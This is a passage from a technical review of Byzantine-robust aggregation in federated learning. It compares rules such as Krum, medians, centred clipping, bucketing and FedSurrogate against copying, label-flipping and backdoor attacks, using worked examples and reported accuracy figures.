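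In the extreme case, a malicious client sends an exact copy of an honest client's update. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a filter that judges updates by their content cannot remove the copy without also removing the original. Copies can do harm by giving one client's data too much influence. In a test with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, copying reduced Krum's accuracy to 37 per cent when clients had different data. Plain averaging reached 93 per cent, because the copies could gain no more than their share of the total weight. When clients had similar data, every rule stayed above 90 per cent.

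A small shift matters because attackers can repeat it in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, shifts of 0.5 add up to 50, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically adds up to within about 10 of zero. Over 10,000 rounds, the totals are 5,000 and about 100. An attacker's effect on the aggregate is smaller than its own shift, but it accumulates in the same way. A small bias in the median that is harmless in one round can therefore become serious if attackers keep pushing it the same way.

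Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) found in *A Little Is Enough* that changes within the ordinary variation of honest updates could defeat the defences of the time.

Playing devil's advocate, a NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) objected to this finding. The reviewer summarised the paper's message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was a tautology. The reviewer wanted more analysis of what was wrong with the hypothesis, in particular whether honest updates vary too much for robust statistics to work. Another reviewer drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Work on robust aggregation had assumed that an attacker must deviate widely to do harm, and this reviewer took evidence against that assumption as a reason to doubt whether robust aggregation was enough.

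The objection is logically correct, at least for Krum. Krum's proof assumes that the gradient is much larger than the noise, so a failure under heavy noise doesn't contradict it. But the proof gives little protection if ordinary training rarely meets that condition, so an operator has to know whether the assumption holds before relying on it.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, supplied much of the missing analysis. Their assumptions are ordinary ones: all clients have the same kind of data, the noise has a finite variance σ², and the same clients are malicious throughout. They consider any method whose result would not change if the server shuffled the clients' names separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all belong to this class when they use only the current round's gradients. In the worst case,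 such a method leaves an expected loss above the minimum of at least the order of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of attackers. More rounds do not remove this error. (The proof does need a certain number of attackers, about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it does not cover a single attacker.) The failure is therefore more than a breach of one rule's special conditions. It follows from ignoring which client sent what in the past.

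The second reviewer also asked about DRACO, a defence that makes no assumption about what attackers send. In DRACO, several clients compute the same gradients, so the server can correct false ones by comparing them. *Learning from History* replies that such methods suit a data centre, where the operator controls the machines, but not federated learning, where each client's data stays with the client.

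### Larger batches and momentum

The simplest way to reduce noise is for each client to use more examples per round. With 25 times as many, the standard deviation in the bell-curve example falls from 1 to 0.2. The same shift of 0.5 is now 2.5 standard deviations, and a filter with a 5 per cent false-positive rate catches it about 80 per cent of the time. An attacker can bring the detection rate back down to 13 per cent by reducing its shift to 0.1, but it then does only a fifth of the harm. Larger batches therefore limit the harm an undetected attacker can do.

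Larger batches reduce only the differences caused by noise. If the honest values have a standard deviation of 1 because the clients' data differ, the filter would catch a shift of 0.5 only 13 per cent of the time, even if each client used every example it has. In the digit experiment without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues note that larger batches easily solve the problem when clients have similar data, but leave a large drop in accuracy when each client has different digits.

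Momentum reduces noise without using more examples per round. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, client i sends a running average:

new mᵢ = β × old mᵢ + (1 − β) × gᵢ

With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Independent noise partly cancels, but a constant bias does not, so the accumulation that makes small biases harmful also makes them easier to notice. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum, combined with a suitable robust rule, removes the permanent error. Over T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to

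√( (σ²/T) × (1/n + δ) )

The attackers still slow training down, because the δ term does not shrink as more honest clients join.

The proof requires the same clients to be malicious throughout. If attackers can change identity between rounds, the server can't use past updates to learn who is honest, and the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. Clients must also return often, as in Otsuka and colleagues' method.

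A suitable rule must make no error when there are no attackers, which the median and Krum do not achieve. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping. The server starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

This shortens each update's difference from v to at most τ and then averages. Every client has some influence, but none can move the result by more than τ/n. Unusual honest clients can therefore still affect the result, which Krum would prevent. But a good value of τ depends on how much honest updates vary, which the server does not know. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* criticises this requirement and notes that the proof holds only when attackers make up less than 1/9.7 of the clients, or about 10 per cent.

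Momentum makes each client's update a more accurate estimate of that client's own gradient, but it does not remove heterogeneity, because those gradients still differ from one client to another.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

The server can make clients' updates more alike by mixing them before it applies a robust rule. Bucketing does this by averaging updates within groups, as the grouped median does, but the server draws new random groups, or buckets, in each round and can apply any robust rule to the averages. Buckets of s clients reduce the variance of the honest inputs by a factor of s, but the malicious share of the inputs may also grow by up to a factor of s.

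If 5 of 25 clients are malicious, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which at most 5 are corrupt. Buckets of three give only 9 averages, so 5 corrupt ones would be a majority. Bucketing therefore tolerates fewer attackers than the original rule could.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Karimireddy and colleagues measured on handwritten digits when clients had different data, with buckets of two. The columns with no attackers use the data in which some digits are rare. In the other columns, 5 of the 25 clients are attackers that copy an honest client.

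| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Copying | Copying, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helps the rules that had done badly, and the geometric median nearly matches the plain average. But no robust rule beats the plain average against copying, with or without bucketing.

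Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. Suppose there are seven clients, all honest, four sending 1 and three sending −1, and the server is set to tolerate two attackers. The honest average is 0.14, but the median is 1. After mixing, each 1 becomes 0.6, the average of four 1s and one −1, and each −1 becomes −0.2, the average of three −1s and two 1s. The median is now 0.6, about half as far from the honest average as before.

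If the original rule has coefficient κ, the mixed version has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

For the coordinate-wise median with one attacker among 100 clients, the method lowers the proven upper limit from about 4.1 to 0.41. With ten attackers, the limit rises from 5.1 to 5.4. The method may still help in practice, since these are only upper limits.

It did help considerably in the tests reported in *Fixing by Mixing*. The tests used 17 clients with very different sets of handwritten digits, 4 of them malicious, and five kinds of attack. The table gives each combination's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most. Without attackers or defences, the model reached 98.0 per cent.

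| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse here, although it had helped against copying. Nearest-neighbour mixing gave the best results for every rule, but accuracy was still at least 19 percentage points lower than in training without attackers. These figures are generous because each is the highest accuracy reached during training, and an operator without trusted test data would not know when to stop.

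Mixing cannot remove the permanent error caused by differences in honest data. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, the worst-case squared gradient is at least on the order of δG². This bound vanishes when G is 0, meaning that one model suits every honest client perfectly. Honest gradients then all approach zero as training succeeds, so an attacker's update increasingly stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that training converges to the best model in this case if B and the share of attackers are small enough.

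They argue that modern models are often large enough to meet this condition. That is plausible for photographs, where clients agree on what the pictures show, but less so for a phone keyboard. Two people may type the same words and continue differently, and no model can predict both continuations with certainty.

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) write in *PRODIGY* that robust rules still degrade significantly when clients' data differ, even with momentum and mixing. Their method raises a client's score if its update is close to many others, but lowers it if its nearest neighbours are suspiciously uniform. This combines the logic of Krum with that of FoolsGold. Attackers whose updates vary as much as honest ones would avoid the penalty for uniformity. The method also needs a value for f.

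Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, object instead that most defences give the same weight to every client that passes the filter. If the remaining clients have many examples of one class and few of another, equal weights give the rarer class too little influence. Their server adjusts the clients' weights during training to reduce the weighted loss, while capping each weight and limiting how many clients can have a nonzero weight. This can correct an imbalance among honest clients, but the server has to use losses that the clients report, and a malicious client can report a false one. The method also relies on premise 2, that honest gradients form a coherent group.

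### When the plain average does better

The copying test suggests that plain averaging may be a good choice when attackers cannot stray far from honest behaviour. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for clients that have false labels in their data but otherwise follow the training program exactly. Its example is a secure email system in which hostile users can mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the software.

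Two distances determine the result. Let ξ be the greatest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the greatest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and that same average. If a share δ of clients is poisoned, the plain average is

(1 − δ) × honest average + δ × poisoned average

If a fraction δ of clients is poisoned and their updates lie within a distance A of the honest average, the plain mean differs from that average by at most δA. A robust rule's error depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between an honest client's update and the honest average, because the rule may reject honest clients as outliers even if the poisoned clients do little harm. Peng and colleagues show that no robust rule can guarantee an error smaller than ξ × δ/(1 − 2δ), or ξ itself if that is less.

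The errors that remain after training are proportional to the squares of these distances. If A equals ξ and 10 per cent of clients are poisoned, the factor is 0.01 for the plain average and at least 0.016 for a robust rule. At 30 per cent, the factors are 0.09 and at least 0.56. These are worst-case guarantees, so a robust rule may still do better in a particular case.

The result has two conditions. First, A must be finite. Peng and colleagues prove this for a simple type of classifier, whose gradient cannot exceed a limit set by the size of the inputs, whatever the labels are. They also measured A in small neural networks and found that it stayed bounded. Second, honest data must differ enough for ξ to be about as large as A, as happens, for example, when each honest client has examples of only one class.

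The experiments used ten clients, one of them with false labels. When each client had a different class, plain averaging was the most accurate method on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. With the simple classifier on handwritten digits, however, it was clearly worse than the robust rules when clients had similar data, and other rules also did best when the differences were moderate. The setting with one class per client is also unusual. With ten classes and ten clients, the poisoned client presumably had all the examples of one class, so no method could have learned that class correctly. Plain averaging's advantage would then come from how well it preserved the other nine.

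The case for robust rules against clients that can send anything still holds. For such clients A has no limit, and a single one can set the plain average to any value. Peng and colleagues' guarantee holds even when most clients have poisoned data, which would be impossible if those clients could send arbitrary updates. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) supports treating Byzantine clients and poisoned data as separate threats, because it finds that Byzantine clients can do more harm to a model's performance on new data.

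The choice of rule therefore depends on what the system prevents clients from doing. Google's newer system, which trains on data that phones upload, is closer to Peng and colleagues' setting. However, their proof covers only false labels, and an attacker who controls a phone could also falsify the inputs. If clients compute their own updates on machines they control, the server cannot assume that they will do nothing worse than mislabel data.

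Even for label poisoning, the advantage of averaging over robust rules depends on the setting. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies networks without a server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. When data differ greatly between clients in these networks, a weighted average can beat robust rules if, for example, the poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the poisoned share within neighbourhoods. A client surrounded by poisoned neighbours has no local honest majority for a robust rule to use, but averaging can still let honest clients farther away influence its model.

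## Attacks confined to a narrow part of the task

Because a targeted attack affects only a few inputs, most of a malicious client's update can look the same as an honest one. The target may be a single class, as in some label-flipping attacks, or a rare kind of input. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. The original training and test data contained no such pictures. Across several tasks, attacks of this type succeeded when only 0.5 to 1 per cent of all clients were malicious.

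Both kinds of attack are difficult cases for premise 3, that a harmful update lies measurably outside the honest ones.

### Close to the honest average but wrong on rare inputs

Theorems about robust aggregation rules guarantee that the server's result is close to the average of the honest clients' updates. Closeness here means distance over all parameters together, and even a small distance can be enough to change the model's answer on one kind of input.

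Suppose a spam filter has a weight for each of a million words. It scores a message by adding up the weights of the words in it, and blocks the message if the score is above zero. One of the words occurs in only one message in 10,000. A spam message containing that word scores 0.5, so the filter blocks it. If attackers lower the word's weight by 1, the message scores −0.5 and gets through. The scores of messages without the word don't change.

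This attack moves the model a distance of 1. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest updates were a distance of 10 from their average, a variance of 100. With one attacker among 100 clients, even the best possible rule has a robustness coefficient of about 0.01, so its guarantee allows an error of √(0.01 × 100) = 1, which is enough for this attack.

The guarantees for a whole course of training have the same gap, because they limit the gradient of the average loss. If rare inputs make up a share p of the data, then

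average gradient = (1 − p) × gradient on ordinary inputs + p × gradient on rare inputs

Suppose the rare inputs make up a share p of 0.5 per cent, the average gradient has length 0.01 and the gradient on ordinary inputs is zero. The gradient on the rare inputs then has length 0.01/0.005 = 2. Training looks almost finished when judged by the average gradient, but the model may still be badly wrong on the rare inputs.

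*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It classifies backdoors by δ, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Outlier filters and robust rules work well when δ is large. But these defences have to accept some updates for the model to learn, so they must also accept a malicious update whose δ is small enough.

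This argument alone doesn't show that the accepted update does harm, since a very small change might have no effect. In experiments, however, Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks against 13 existing defences and broke all of them with at most 4 malicious clients out of 20, and some with only one. Their attackers knew every honest update and all the server's settings, as the usual worst-case threat model assumes.

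Wang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a model contains a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This result concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out a filter that catches most real backdoors.

### Dilution in the distance between updates

Suppose honest clients' values for each of a million parameters vary independently around a common average, with standard deviation s. A malicious client shifts 100 of its values by 4s. The table shows how this changes its squared distance from an honest client when the server computes that distance over all the parameters and over only the 100 shifted ones.

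| | All 1,000,000 parameters | The 100 shifted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared distance between two honest updates | 2,000,000s² | 200s² |
| Standard deviation of that distance | about 2,800s² | about 28s² |
| Amount that the attack adds, 100 × (4s)² | 1,600s² | 1,600s² |
| The same amount in standard deviations | 0.6 | 57 |

The first row follows because the difference between two honest values has variance 2s². The attack raises the squared distance over the whole update by less than 0.1 per cent, so a filter with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would catch it only about 14 per cent of the time. Measuring each client's distance from the honest average instead of from one other client would reduce the noise, but the detection rate would still be only about 30 per cent. A filter applied to the 100 shifted parameters alone would reliably catch the attack.

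The server therefore has the evidence but must know which values to examine. In this idealised case, it can do without that knowledge by counting how many of a client's values lie more than 4s from the average. If the values follow a bell curve, an honest client has about 63 such values, give or take 8, and the malicious client has about 50 more. But an attacker that shifts 400 values by 2s adds the same 1,600s² to the squared distance and only about 9 values to the count. Honest clients with unusual data will also have many extreme values, which makes the count less useful in practice.

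The coordinate-wise median avoids this dilution by treating each parameter separately, but it reduces the shift without eliminating it. If 20 of 100 clients send values that are 4s too high, the median rises by about 0.3s, compared with 0.8s for the plain average.

### Dilution in test results

Overall accuracy hides a narrow failure in the same way. If the target makes up 0.5 per cent of inputs, a model that gets all of them wrong loses at most half a percentage point. On a test set of 5,000 pictures, the accuracy of a model that is right 97.6 per cent of the time varies by about 0.2 points through chance alone, so a fall of half a point might attract little attention. The failure would be obvious if accuracy were measured separately on the 25 affected pictures, because it would drop from nearly all correct to none.

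Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) measured this effect in *Federated Art Chase* with ten clients who trained a model to recognise ten kinds of sketch. When all the clients relabelled their circles as donuts, the final model classified 97.8 per cent of circles as donuts, but overall accuracy fell by only 9.7 points because circles were a tenth of the test set. A backdoor planted by three malicious clients was even less visible. It lowered accuracy on unmarked sketches by 0.3 points, but the model classified 22 per cent of non-donut sketches as donuts when they had a small mark in the corner.

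*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) cites an older experiment that shows how few clients may be enough to harm one class. When 4 per cent of clients flipped labels, the model's recall on the attacked class of clothing pictures (the share of them it recognised) fell by 10 per cent. With ten equally common classes, that would reduce overall accuracy by about one point at most.

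Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied models that generate a picture for a requested label. If malicious clients relabel pictures of 3s as 2s, the model learns a mixture:

pictures generated for "2" = (1 − β) × true 2s + β × 3s

If the classes are equally common and 10 per cent of clients relabel all their 3s as 2s, the share of wrong pictures among those labelled 2, β, is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. Shah and Ghosh prove that for small β, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of this mixture from the true 2s grows in proportion to β². Halving β therefore reduces this signal to about a quarter.

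The measurements do not follow the formula closely. On handwritten characters, the divergence jumped from 0.4 without an attack to 40 when β was 9 per cent, and it was no higher in a test with β at 50 per cent. The weakness is also specific to that measure. A classifier would label roughly a fraction β of the generated pictures as 3s, and that fraction would rise in direct proportion to the damage.

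### When few honest clients know the answer

Even when most clients are honest, attackers may outnumber the honest clients whose data are relevant to a narrow part of the task. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and only 8 of the 90 honest clients have any examples of a certain class. For a parameter that affects only this class, those 8 clients send 1, the other 82 honest clients send 0 because their data contain no information about it, and the attackers send −1.

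| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the 90 honest clients | 0.09 |
| Plain average of all 100 clients | −0.02 |
| Median of all 100 clients | 0 |
| Median of the 18 clients that claim to have examples | −1 |

The median of all the clients resists the attackers, but even without an attack it ignores the 8 honest clients that have examples of the class, so the model never learns the class. If the server counts only the clients that claim to have examples, the attackers outnumber the honest clients 10 to 8 and control the result. The same problem lowers the breakdown point when some honest clients have flat losses.

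Recommendation systems face this choice for most of their items, because a user's data contain no information about products the user has never tried. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the median to each item separately, using only the clients that send an update for it. In data from the game platform Steam, 97 per cent of items had fewer than 200 interactions. If 5 per cent of clients were malicious, an item could receive up to 197 malicious updates, which would be 80 per cent of the updates for a game with 50 genuine users. Attacking every game at once would require each malicious client to claim an implausible number of interactions. The paper acknowledges that a server could monitor for such claims, but an attacker interested in a single game would not need to make them.

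The number of clients can also overstate the danger. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the server used plain averaging, and the success of label flipping depended on how many of the circles the attackers held:

| Malicious clients | Their share of all circles in training (per cent) | Circles classified as donuts after 50 rounds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
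| 3 of 10 | 64.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 97.8 |

Five malicious clients with half of the weight did no damage, while three did some damage because they held most of the circles. Each row comes from a single run, and the clients adjusted only the last layer of a model that already recognised circles, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The five-client row is still a counterexample to the idea that the share of malicious clients determines the harm.

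Filters can remove honest clients from a part of the task where they are already a minority. *FedPCA* (2025) reports that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than ordinary clients. A filter that removes clients with high losses may therefore exclude the few honest clients that could correct a false label.

### Checks on individual classes

If an attack targets one class, the server can look at the parameters for that class alone. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, explain why these parameters contain the strongest evidence. A classifier's last layer has one output for each class, and the model turns these outputs into probabilities. With the usual loss function, the error signal for class i is

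pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i, and yᵢ is 1 if the label is i and 0 otherwise. Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its error signal.

Suppose the model sees a picture of a 7 and assigns probabilities of 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 8. An honest client's error signals are −0.1 for 7 and 0.1 for 8. A malicious client that has labelled the picture as an 8 gets 0.9 for 7 and −0.9 for 8. Its signals have the opposite signs and are nine times as large, or 99 times as large once the model's confidence in the 7 rises to 0.99. The malicious client therefore becomes easier to distinguish from honest clients as training succeeds, although their signals for every other class still agree.

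ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.2 million parameters in its ten-class version, but only 1,026 of them feed directly into the outputs for any two classes. The whole last layer has 5,130, and *FL-Defender* (2022) warns that even there, the many parameters unrelated to the attack can make it hard to detect. Jebreel and colleagues therefore have the server identify the two classes probably involved, cluster the clients using only the last-layer parameters for those classes, and filter out the suspicious group.

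They still assume that attackers make up at most half of the clients with examples of the attacked class, except in the extreme case where each client has only one class. This assumption fails when 10 attackers and 8 honest clients have such examples, even though 90 per cent of all clients are honest.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, use accuracy instead. Each client tests the current model on its own data and reports how many examples of each class the model got right. The server pools these reports to estimate the model's accuracy Âₖ on each class k, giving more weight to clients it trusts. It then calculates

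residual of client j = reported accuracy − Σₖ πⱼₖÂₖ

where πⱼₖ is the share of client j's examples that belong to class k. Suppose the model recognises 50 per cent of cats and 90 per cent of trucks. A client with 80 per cent cats and 20 per cent trucks should report 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 per cent. If it does, its residual is zero, even if most other clients report 75 per cent. A client that has swapped the two labels would report a much lower figure, since the model would disagree with most of its labels.

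In a test with no attackers and 20 clients with very different data, a filter that used accuracies uncorrected for each client's mix of classes excluded 18.3 honest clients on average. With the correction, it excluded none.

Rahman and colleagues combine the residual with a check on the direction of each client's last-layer update. With 8 attackers among 20 clients and moderately different data, their filter caught every attacker and excluded no honest clients, while FLAME caught 42 per cent of the attackers. The lack of false positives is partly due to a limit of 8 exclusions, which meant the server could not exclude any honest clients once it had excluded all 8 attackers. With smaller shares of attackers, the false-positive rate was up to 14 per cent.

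In the hardest case, the outcome depends on who holds most of the examples of a class. When clients' data differed greatly and attackers reported accuracies on their original, correct labels, the filter caught only 1 of 24 attackers over three runs. Suppose attackers hold 90 per cent of the examples of a class and report 60 per cent accuracy, while honest clients report 80 per cent. If the server trusts all clients equally, it compares them with a pooled estimate of 62 per cent, which comes mostly from the attackers' own reports. The attackers' residual on that class is then −2 points, although they are 20 points below the honest clients.

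These attackers also swapped labels in all ten classes, so the experiments do not show how well the method detects an attack on a single class. When attackers relabelled only a quarter of their examples, the filter still detected all of them. However, the final model was slightly less accurate than with plain averaging (72.1 against 73.6 per cent), because excluding the attackers also excluded their correctly labelled data.

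### FedSurrogate

Class checks suit label flipping, but a backdoor can involve other parts of the network. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, have the server search for the affected layers again in every round. Their method has four steps:

1. **Selecting layers.** For each layer, the server computes the cosine distance between every two clients' updates and takes the average. It divides this by the median across layers and selects the five layers with the highest values, where clients disagree most about direction.
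2. **Clustering.** It groups the clients by their updates to these five layers alone, with the density-based algorithm that FLAME uses. The largest group, which must contain more than half of the clients, becomes the trusted group, and all the others become suspects.
3. **Correcting errors in both directions.** The server gives each client a score based on a fixed set of middle and late layers, averaged over all rounds so far. It moves trusted clients with unusually high scores to the suspects. It also returns suspects to the trusted group if their score is no higher than 0.4 and no higher than the suspects' median.
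4. **Replacing updates.** For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the suspect's other layers. In the final average, these mixed updates have a weight of 0.3, returned clients have 0.7 and the rest of the trusted group have 1.

Step 1 counters dilution by limiting the later comparison to five layers instead of the whole network. Step 3 addresses both kinds of mistake that a clustering filter can make. Step 4 reduces the harm from a false positive, because an honest client that the server wrongly flags still contributes most of its layers.

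The paper describes high scores in step 3 as typical of honest clients, but its rules treat them as suspicious. The formula gives a high score to a client whose model has moved farther than average in the direction of the average update. In the experiments, malicious clients trained for five passes over their data per round and honest clients for two, so malicious clients may have scored higher partly because they trained longer. An attacker that trained for the usual two passes might be harder to catch.

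Abacha and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious. The clients had different mixes of classes, and all took part in each of 100 rounds. The malicious clients poisoned 30 per cent of their data and used three attacks. In the first, every malicious client used the whole trigger, and in the second, each used only a piece of it. The third, Neurotoxin, confined the malicious changes to parameters that honest clients rarely alter. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, averaged over the three attacks.

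| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.1 | 81.9 | – | – |
| FLAME | 83.3 | 1.8 | 99.9 | 31.9 |
| FedGrad | 81.7 | 33.9 | 67.0 | 74.6 |
| FedSurrogate | 87.7 | 1.8 | 99.4 | 7.5 |

Across all four datasets and three attacks, FedSurrogate kept the attack success rate below 2.1 per cent, with a false-positive rate between 1.1 and 9.1 per cent. FLAME stopped the backdoors about as well, but its false-positive rate was 31 to 32 per cent in every case. The rate probably varied so little because FLAME requires the accepted group to contain more than half of the clients. If the server accepts the smallest permitted group, 11 of 20 clients, it rejects 9. If 4 of those are malicious, the other 5 are 31 per cent of the 16 honest clients. FedSurrogate therefore improves on FLAME mainly by keeping more honest data,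 which makes it more accurate.

The paper also states that FedSurrogate had the lowest false-positive rate in every combination of dataset and attack, but its results contain exceptions. Against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, FoolsGold flagged 1.0 per cent of honest clients and caught 99.8 per cent of attackers, while FedSurrogate flagged 7.9 per cent and caught 98.8 per cent.

The method fails before attackers make up half of the clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed below 1.6 per cent with up to 35 per cent of clients malicious, but rose to 15 per cent with 40 per cent malicious and 75 per cent with 45 per cent malicious. A likely reason is that the trusted group needs at least 11 members. At 45 per cent, there are 9 attackers and exactly 11 honest clients, so if even one honest client is left out, the group must include an attacker.

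Very small numbers of attackers could cause a different problem in step 1, where the server might select the layers on which honest clients differ most. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, 64 of the 190 pairs consist of an honest and a malicious client, so disagreement between the two sides strongly affects a layer's average. With one attacker among 100 clients, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2 per cent, are mixed in this way. The tests did not include cases with fewer than 10 per cent malicious clients.

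### Looking where past attacks were found

FedGrad, one of the filters in the same comparison, always inspects the last layer. On CIFAR-10, it caught every attacker that used ordinary triggers. Against the Neurotoxin attack, it caught 1 per cent of the attackers and flagged 98 per cent of the honest clients as malicious, and the backdoor worked almost every time.

FedSurrogate is better protected against this because it selects new layers in each round, but attackers can still make its detection less accurate. Abacha and colleagues tested an attack that alters only the layers a backdoor depends on. On CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate rose to 16.4 per cent and the detection rate fell to 95.5 per cent, although the attack success rate stayed at about 1 per cent. They also designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence, in which malicious clients made their updates resemble honest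 ones. Neither had a success rate above 2.6 per cent.

Checking every measurement separately gives a filter more chances to flag an honest client. Suppose an attack shifts one measurement by three standard deviations. A filter that checks only that measurement, with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, catches the attack 91 per cent of the time. To keep the same overall false-positive rate across 1,000 independent checks, the filter must make each check stricter, and the check on the shifted measurement then catches the attack only 19 per cent of the time.

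*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* argues that an attacker who suppresses one sign of a backdoor usually creates another, so it proposes combining many kinds of evidence. Its defence, FedMAST, examines 22 features of each update, including length, direction and the share of change in particular layers. It also checks pairs of features that should vary together, and tracks gradual changes in each client's updates over many rounds. One test used an attack designed to keep length, direction and concentration in particular layers close to normal. The backdoor succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time with FedMAST, 33 per cent with FLAME and nearly 100 per cent with MultiKrum.

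This result supports the view for one attack but does not prove that every backdoor leaves a trace. The attackers in that test did not see the current honest updates or the server's thresholds, so they had less information than the usual Byzantine model assumes. Tracking gradual changes also requires clients to return often under a stable identity.

A server can instead avoid sharing the layers that are easiest to misuse. In *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), clients share only the layers that extract features from an input, and each client keeps its own final classifier. An attacker's false link between a feature and a label then stays in the attacker's classifier. The method kept backdoor success low even when 90 per cent of clients were malicious, without detecting any of them. But a client with no examples of a rare class cannot learn from other clients how to label it, and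 such learning is often a reason for joining the federation.

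## Detection when attackers are few

Premise 4 of the argument for detection is that a filter's errors are tolerable when attackers are rare. Rarity does limit the harm. With f attackers among n clients, the lowest coefficient any rule can have is f/(n − 2f), a bound that Bareilles and colleagues also use. Among 1,000 clients, this minimum is about 0.01 with 10 attackers and 2 with 400.

Finding the attackers is a different task from robust aggregation, and it can become harder as their number falls. A filter then has fewer attackers to catch and more honest clients to flag by mistake. If the server samples clients each round, most rounds include no attackers. A lone attacker can also be harder to spot because no other attackers are sending similar updates.

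### Most flagged clients are honest

Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a filter catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest clients. It flags 9 attackers and 99 honest clients, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged clients are malicious. In general, if q is the malicious share of clients, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged clients that are malicious = qD ÷ (qD + (1 − q)F)

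FLAME wrongly flagged about 31 per cent of honest clients in the tests by Abacha and colleagues. At that rate, a filter would flag about 307 of the 990 honest clients here. FedSurrogate's rate of 7.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 would mean about 74 honest clients alongside all or nearly all of the 10 attackers. In the original test, with 4 attackers among 20 clients, the same rates meant that about 77 per cent of flagged clients were malicious. With 10 among 1,000, the figure is 12 per cent, although the filter is no worse. (This assumes that the rates stay the same when attackers are rarer, which those tests did not check.)

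A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attackers. The table assumes that honest clients' scores follow a bell curve and that an attack shifts a client's score by three standard deviations.

| False-positive rate | Honest clients flagged, of 990 | Attackers flagged, of 10 | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 9.1 | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 7.5 | 43% |
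| 0.1% | 1 | 4.6 | 82% |

Whether these errors are tolerable depends on what the server does with a flagged client. If it only leaves the update out of one round, the first filter helps, because it removes 9 of the 10 attackers and keeps 891 honest clients, cutting the malicious share of the average from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Losing 99 honest updates at random would make the average only about 5 per cent noisier. The more serious problem is that the filter may exclude the same honest clients, those with unusual data, in every round.

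If the operator permanently bars flagged clients or refuses to pay them, it punishes 11 honest clients for every attacker. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to defend for a filter that limits harm than for one that identifies attackers.

### Rounds with no attacker

Suppose one of 1,000 clients is malicious and the server draws 10 at random for each round. The attacker then takes part in 1 per cent of rounds. In the other 99 per cent, any flag the filter raises is a false alarm.

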